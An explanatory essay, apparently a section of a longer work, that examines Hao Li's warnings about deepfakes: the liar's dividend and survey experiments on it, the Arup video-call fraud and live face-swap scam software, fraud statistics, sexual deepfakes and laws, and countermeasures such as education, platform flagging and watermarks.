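Li also warned at Davos that people could dismiss real footage as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron (2019) had already named the advantage a person gains by doing this the "liar's dividend", a term Li didn't use. Several experts feared this more than a deepfake of a candidate in 2020, according to CNET's *Deepfakes' biggest threat to the 2020 US election isn't what you'd think* (2020).

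A politician embarrassed by a genuine recording can claim that it is a deepfake. Voters can't examine the file themselves, so they judge the claim by how common they think such fakes are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they believe 1 in 100 embarrassing clips is fake, and that every politician denies such clips, whether guilty or not. The denial is then no evidence either way, and voters should still consider the clip 99% likely to be genuine. If they come to believe that 30 in 100 are fake, they should be only 70% sure. Liars therefore benefit from other people's fakes and from warnings about fakes, so Li's demonstrations, which he hoped would make the public more careful, could help them too.

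The BBC's reporter illustrated the point with João Doria, the governor of São Paulo. In 2018 a video circulated that allegedly showed Doria, who is married, at an orgy. Doria called it a deepfake, and nobody has been able to prove conclusively that it wasn't. The case supports Li's remark about the difficulty of proof, but it doesn't show that lying works, since Doria may have been telling the truth. In a clearer example from 2024, Trump claimed that the Harris campaign had posted AI-generated pictures of a large rally crowd. The Cairo Review printed one of the photographs, which was authentic. The tactic is older than public awareness of deepfakes. In 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, dismissed recordings of his offensive remarks as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic.

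Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether such denials work. Between February 2021 and November 2022 they ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant read a report or watched a video of a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or a statement, invented by the researchers, in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version of the statement stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and the other blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then said how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

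The table shows the gain in support, compared with no response, in the two experiments that used video. Gains are measured in standard deviations; the standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. Researchers in the field generally call 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.

| Statement | Text, Feb. 2021 | Text, Nov. 2022 | Video, Feb. 2021 | Video, Nov. 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | no clear gain | no clear gain |
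| Opponents are to blame | 0.15 | 0.21 | no clear gain | 0.14 |

In the first experiment, 44% of those who read the text report and saw no response opposed the politician. A false denial cut this to between 32% and 34%, and even supporters of the other party became slightly less opposed. But denials mostly failed against video, which is the evidence Li was talking about. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people find video too believable to dismiss. They also note that the comparison is flawed because the politician had to make a bolder claim about the video, alleging that somebody had made a deepfake, than about the text, where denying the story was enough.

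Another of their experiments compared the claim of misinformation with a plain denial and with an apology. The claim produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but its lead over the plain denial was too small to be statistically significant. Politicians may therefore be getting the usual benefit of denial, which predates deepfakes. That benefit almost disappeared when participants read a fact-check straight after the false claim.

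The excuse worked against video only once, in November 2022, and that result is harder to interpret. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in the first experiment, so growing awareness may have made the excuse more plausible. But that experiment also ran just after an election, when partisan feeling was high, and recruited people through a different company. It also predates the video generators that ordinary people can now use. In 2026, volunteers in a study by Shykula and colleagues doubted some real clips without any politician prompting them. A politician who dismisses a real video as a deepfake today may find a more receptive audience, but that is a guess until someone repeats the experiment.

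A voter who wants to check a disputed clip has few good options. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026, and most could not identify AI-generated images, sound or video, even those they had made themselves. Chatbots are what many people have at hand, but they aren't dedicated detectors, so these results don't refute Patrini's optimism about forensic tools.

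Some experts fear a wider loss of trust. Nate Persily of Stanford said in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that Americans are losing faith in institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI makes this worse. Bode and Groome report similar worries among election officials in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026). Schiff and colleagues looked for such an effect and found that a politician's false claim did not lower trust in the media compared with silence. However, each participant saw only one or two such claims, and trust was already low (23% to 33% of those who saw no denial trusted the media).

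Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, so Li's warning about countries with limited digital literacy is almost untested. The most serious case Schiff and colleagues mention is from Gabon, where the government released a video in which the president appeared healthy. An allegation that the video was a deepfake helped spur a failed military coup.

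## Live impersonation, fraud and sexual imagery, 2020 to 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2020, visitors could look into a screen that worked like a mirror and see themselves with the face of Will Smith, Michelle Obama or Leonardo DiCaprio. Li told fxguide that thousands of people tried Pinscreen's installation, and that letting world leaders play with the technology was the best way to show them its dangers. Many of them already knew about deepfakes but hadn't expected them to work live.

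A live fake is dangerous in a different way from the election videos Li discussed at the same meeting. Journalists and a candidate's staff can examine a campaign video because it is public, but on a video call, one or two people have to decide within minutes whether to trust the face on the screen.

### What the Davos installation could do

In Li's live demonstration on PBS seven months earlier, a reporter's expressions had animated a celebrity's face. At Davos, the software put a celebrity's face on the visitor's head, using a standard Logitech webcam with no depth sensor. Li's team reached 25 frames a second by using powerful graphics processors and running parts of the work in parallel.

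The deepfake programs then circulating online needed days of training on specific people to give good results, whereas Pinscreen's system worked on a new visitor immediately. But thick-framed glasses could cause problems for the live version because nobody in the training data wore glasses, and Li said a slower system gave sharper and more natural results.

A fraudster could put anyone in front of the system's camera, as long as there was enough footage of the target. Pinscreen used tens of thousands of frames for each celebrity, and 30,000 frames at 25 frames a second come to only 20 minutes of video. Many company executives have that much footage online, though a good training set also needs varied angles and expressions.

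### Li's scenario and the Hong Kong fraud

In March 2021 Li described how someone could misuse a live face swap. *An interview with Hao Li* (Vitagliano, 2021) paraphrases his example, in which an intruder breaks into Li's email account, joins the interview call in his place and uses a real-time deepfake to look like him, and the interviewer has no obvious way to know.

Nearly three years later, criminals used a similar plan against Arup, a British engineering firm. An employee in Hong Kong received an email from someone posing as the chief financial officer at the British head office. The email invited the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024. Everyone on the call except the victim was fake, police said, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The false executive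 spent most of the meeting giving instructions and ended it in a hurry, The Standard reported. Within a week the employee had made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about $25 million, to five local bank accounts.

| Part of the plan | Li's scenario, March 2021 | Hong Kong, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | The intruder controls the real email account | A phishing email in the executive's name |
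| Setting | Video call | Group video call |
| Fake video | Made live | Prepared beforehand from public recordings |
| Conversation | Two-way, as in an interview | None; the victim watched a recording |
| Afterwards | Not described | More instructions by instant message |

Li was right that criminals could combine an email from a trusted name with a familiar face on a video call, but those who defrauded Arup needed less technology than he supposed. Rob Greig, the firm's chief information officer, said in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) that nobody had compromised its systems, and he called the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering". A recording was enough because a senior executive can plausibly give orders and leave, and a junior employee may not interrupt.

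A second, similar fraud took place in Hong Kong in May 2024. After receiving a WhatsApp message, an employee of a trading company joined a video conference of nearly 30 minutes with a fake chief financial officer, then transferred nearly HK$4 million. Police believe the criminals again played altered public footage.

Criminals had already committed this kind of fraud without video in 2019, when they cloned a chief executive's voice and defrauded a British energy company of $243,000. Threatpost called it the first known fraud of its kind to succeed. Bateman (2020), in *Get Ready for Deepfakes to be Used in Financial Scams*, concluded from the case that a deepfake made for one person and sent only to that person may be the hardest kind to stop, which also applies to Arup. Farid (2025), in *Supercharged Frauds and Scams*, describes a larger voice fraud, in which a bank in the United Arab Emirates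 lost $35 million after a call from a supposed company director. That is more than Arup lost, so a fraud of this size does not require the fake face in Li's scenario. Farid writes that a voice can be cloned from as little as 15 seconds of recording.

### Live face swaps for sale

By 2026, software for the live part of Li's scenario was also on sale. A reporter for 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* obtained Haotian AI, a face-swapping program marketed to scammers, and used it on a Microsoft Teams call. A second person, sitting at a gaming laptop, appeared with the reporter's face. The face swap remained convincing when that person pinched their cheek, covered their nose and stroked their chin. Greig had tried something similar after the Arup fraud, with free software and about 45 minutes' work, and found the result unconvincing.

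The program works with WhatsApp, Zoom and other common services and has earned its makers more than $4 million, according to a 404 Media summary quoted in beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*. The investigators think it is probably built on free, open-source tools and that customers are in effect paying for technical support. They also link it to money launderers and to businesses that serve scam compounds in South-East Asia, where large groups of workers defraud people online.

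The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime likewise lists real-time deepfake video and voice calls among these groups' tools, Fortune (2026) reported in July. With AI translation, the groups can also approach victims in many languages at once. The agency estimates that scams across East and South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand caused losses of up to $114.1 billion in 2025, according to Koroleva (2026), in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*. That estimate covers every kind of scam and does not show how much deepfakes contributed.

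The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center and is the first to list losses separately for complaints that mention AI. The table combines the bureau's totals with the AI figures reported by PPC Land, and the percentages are calculated from both.

| Complaints and losses in 2025 | All cases | Cases mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
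| Total losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |

Business email compromise is the category closest to Li's scenario and the Arup fraud, because it covers criminals who pose as executives or suppliers to obtain payments. Only 1% of those losses were linked to AI. This is probably an undercount, since the bureau can count only cases in which the victim mentioned AI, and victims may not notice a successful deepfake. But "AI" also includes written messages and fake profiles, so the $893 million is not a total for deepfakes.

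Hong Kong's numbers are smaller still. A legislator questioning the government cited a reported tenfold rise in deepfake scams in a year, but police had recorded only three deepfake fraud cases since the start of 2023. In the earliest, a gang used face-swapping software and stolen identities to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000. The government later reported three cases for January to November 2024. The tenfold rise may include failed attempts that nobody reported to the police.

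Deepfake fraud is sometimes very costly, but it remains a small part of recorded fraud. That may change quickly, because Haotian AI removes the need for technical skill. In December 2025, Lyu expected the next deepfakes to react to people in real time. Live impersonation also has uses beyond payments. Farid notes that North Korean IT workers have used deepfakes to disguise themselves when applying for jobs at foreign companies.

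### Sexual imagery

Li said much less about sexual deepfakes than about political ones. Speaking about sexual videos in 2019, he told MEL Magazine that celebrities were easy targets because so many pictures of them were online. Not all victims at that time were celebrities. Threatpost described a journalist whose face someone had put into such a video after she became involved in a political controversy. In the same article, Adam Dodge of EndTAB, an organisation that works against technology-enabled abuse, complained that the effect on women was "getting lost in the conversation".

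In 2019 Deeptrace, Patrini's company, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. The count covered only videos its researchers could find, but it suggests that press coverage focused disproportionately on faked politicians. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries for a 2024 paper on synthetic intimate imagery, and 2.2% reported being victims of it.

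Li's explanation no longer holds because, as Farid points out, a maker now needs only one image of the target. Li knew better than most that the need for many pictures was temporary, since Pinscreen's own avatars took only one. The threat has moved from film stars to anyone with a photograph online, including children. Makers use the fakes to humiliate people or extort money. Bateman reported in 2020 that blackmailers had already used synthetic nude photographs against women in India.

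In early 2024 fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread so widely on X that the platform temporarily blocked searches for her name. Li told Combs soon afterwards, "Even if you punish the person, the harm has already been done." The Senate Judiciary Committee said that victims had lost their jobs and might suffer continuing depression or anxiety.

Virginia and California had laws against sexual deepfakes by October 2019, and California's let victims sue. Hong Kong's 2021 law against publishing intimate images without consent also covers AI-altered images and threats to publish them.

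The main US federal law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The DEFIANCE Act, which senators introduced after the Swift images, would let victims sue the people responsible. The Senate passed one version in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. The Senate passed another version in January 2026.

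The removal rule partly addresses Li's objection because it limits the spread of an image without waiting for a trial. But the victim has to discover the image first, and thousands of people can copy it in 48 hours. Li's remark is also true of most crimes, which legislators punish partly to deter the next offender. It is a good reason for adding prevention to punishment, but only weakly supports abandoning punishment.

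### Education as "inoculation"

Li told Vitagliano that researchers couldn't simply stop using the technology, because others would use it anyway. He and other researchers had agreed that the first step was to "inoculate" people by educating them so they could protect themselves, but he added that knowing the risk was "just not enough".

A small study shows one way the inoculation can fail. In *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, Zhang, Xian and Schaub (2025) interviewed seven people who had encountered deepfake fraud. Most had heard of deepfakes, but mainly through celebrity face swaps and political parodies, so they saw them as entertainment and weren't prepared for a believable message from someone they knew. Demonstrations like the one at Davos may reinforce that view, since Li said that some visitors "simply had fun becoming someone else". Seven interviews can't establish how common the problem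 is, and nobody verified that the videos in these accounts were deepfakes.

The participants were most vulnerable when the fake showed someone they knew moderately well, such as a former classmate or a co-worker. One woman recognised a fake of her sister immediately. They also cared more about whether a message made sense than about flaws in the picture. An employee in Hong Kong and a finance chief in Britain probably also know each other moderately well, so the employee would trust the chief but miss an odd mannerism.

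Better education would teach people what to do when someone asks them for money. Hong Kong police advise asking the caller to turn their head, asking questions that test their identity, and confirming the request by phone. Almost any question would have exposed the Arup recording. The head-turning test may already be out of date, given how well Haotian AI coped with a hand across the face. Calling a number the employee already has remains useful however good the fake becomes. Lyu (2026), in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, warns that "simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate".

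None of this helps much with sexual imagery, because the person shown in a video can be humiliated even when viewers know it is fake.

### Flagging by platforms

Li wanted software to flag suspicious material automatically, so a person could look at it before it spread. He also thought users were helping by flagging false content. Evidence from Hong Kong offers some support for this. Police there learned of 21 deepfake clips of officials and celebrities between November 2023 and May 2024, and members of the public had reported 19 of them. Platforms removed all 21 when the police asked, and no one had reported losing money as a direct result of the clips.

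Steel (2026), in *Stolen Faces*, describes a larger case, in which at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts added AI voices and redrawn lips to videos of real influencers to push divisive material about the trade war between the United States and Canada. From 7 August the accounts posted 3,201 videos, which had 22.1 million views by the time of the November report. If platforms were checking such videos before they spread, as Li wanted, the checks didn't work here.

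Social media platforms also can't flag a deepfake in a private call. The closest equivalent is software that checks the caller's face and voice during the conversation. Farid recommends such services, but he co-founded a company that sells one. Labeling an intimate image "manipulated" would be little comfort to the person depicted, and platforms need to remove such images.

### Raising the cost, as with spam

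Because Li expected perfect fakes, he aimed to stop them from spreading at scale rather than to eliminate them. He wanted to make them "as difficult as possible" to produce. He compared the problem to spam email, which nobody has stopped in 20 years, although filters catch most of it and people have learned to distrust the rest.

The comparison works best for crimes that depend on large numbers of attempts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a spammer spends $100 on a million messages and ten recipients each pay $50. A filter that blocks 90% of the messages cuts the spammer's takings from $500 to $50, so the spammer loses money. Now suppose that a fraudster spends $10,000 preparing a fake call that has a 1% chance of bringing in $25 million. Blocking 90% of such calls cuts the expected return from $250,000 to $25,000, which is still a profit. The fraudster can expect to lose money only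 if the defence blocks more than 96% of them. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake out of spite may not expect any money, so this calculation doesn't apply.

Deepfakes have also become cheaper to make. Interpol officials said that cheap AI tools let scam centres approach more victims at high speed even as governments tried to shut the centres down, in The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims* (2026). Free face-swapping software is already in circulation, so it is hard to see how anyone could make deepfakes expensive again. Banks and employers can still make the fraud harder to complete, for example by requiring a second person to approve a large transfer. Bateman made a similar point when he wrote that corporate training and controls could help "inoculate" workers.

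### Watermarks, ownership and global rules

Li doubted that technical marks would solve the problem. He told Vitagliano that people are slow to adopt even simple systems, such as watermarked images and encrypted email, because of the extra effort. This objection is weaker now that some programs add a record of origin without any work by the user. Content Credentials, a standard for attaching such a record to a file, are spreading, and Farid notes that OpenAI's video generator Sora adds them to its output. But a criminal can choose a program that doesn't add one, so a missing record proves little.

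Vitagliano also asked whether people could own their appearance, perhaps through a digital certificate. Li answered that "you can't control it" because anything visible can be copied. Chinese platforms now pay people for licences to use their faces in AI-made dramas, but the contracts may offer little protection once a likeness leaves the marketplace (Vargas, 2026, *AI dramas need actors, so Chinese platforms are turning human faces into stock assets*).

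A newer technique, face blending, makes ownership still harder to enforce. Software turns several faces into lists of numbers that describe features such as the nose, lips and skin, takes a weighted mixture of the lists and generates a new face from the result. Jiang (2026) explains in *AI face blending makes it harder to trace unauthorized use, expert warns* that there may be no single source picture to compare with the fake. The studio of the actor Peng Yuchang complained in November 2026 that someone had used his features in this way.

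Li also hesitated because copying a face isn't always harmful. He mentioned the Tom Cruise deepfakes on TikTok, which he thought made the actor more popular, and jokes about politicians, which he regarded as free speech. These are fair examples for famous people, but popularity doesn't help a private person in a faked sexual video. The law can forbid that use without giving everyone complete ownership of their appearance, and Li did think some regulation might make sense.

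His latest known interviews on the misuse of deepfakes were in February 2024, when he spoke to Combs for the article and for a podcast, The National's *AI-generated deepfake videos, why should we worry?* (2024). In the article he said that it was "very difficult to implement something global" and that the law was not keeping up with the technology. Rules have remained largely national since then. For instance, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Top Chinese Court Issues Sweeping Legal Crackdown on AI Deepfakes* that China's highest court issued 24-part guidance in September 2026 on how lower courts should handle the abuse of AI.

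Fraud makes this a practical problem, because the software seller, the caller, the victim and the bank account may all be in different countries, so the UN agency wants authorities to coordinate across borders. National authorities can still act on the part of a crime that happens in their territory. The Arup money, for example, went into five accounts in Hong Kong, where local banks could have questioned the payments. But the police received the first report only after all 15 transfers had gone through.
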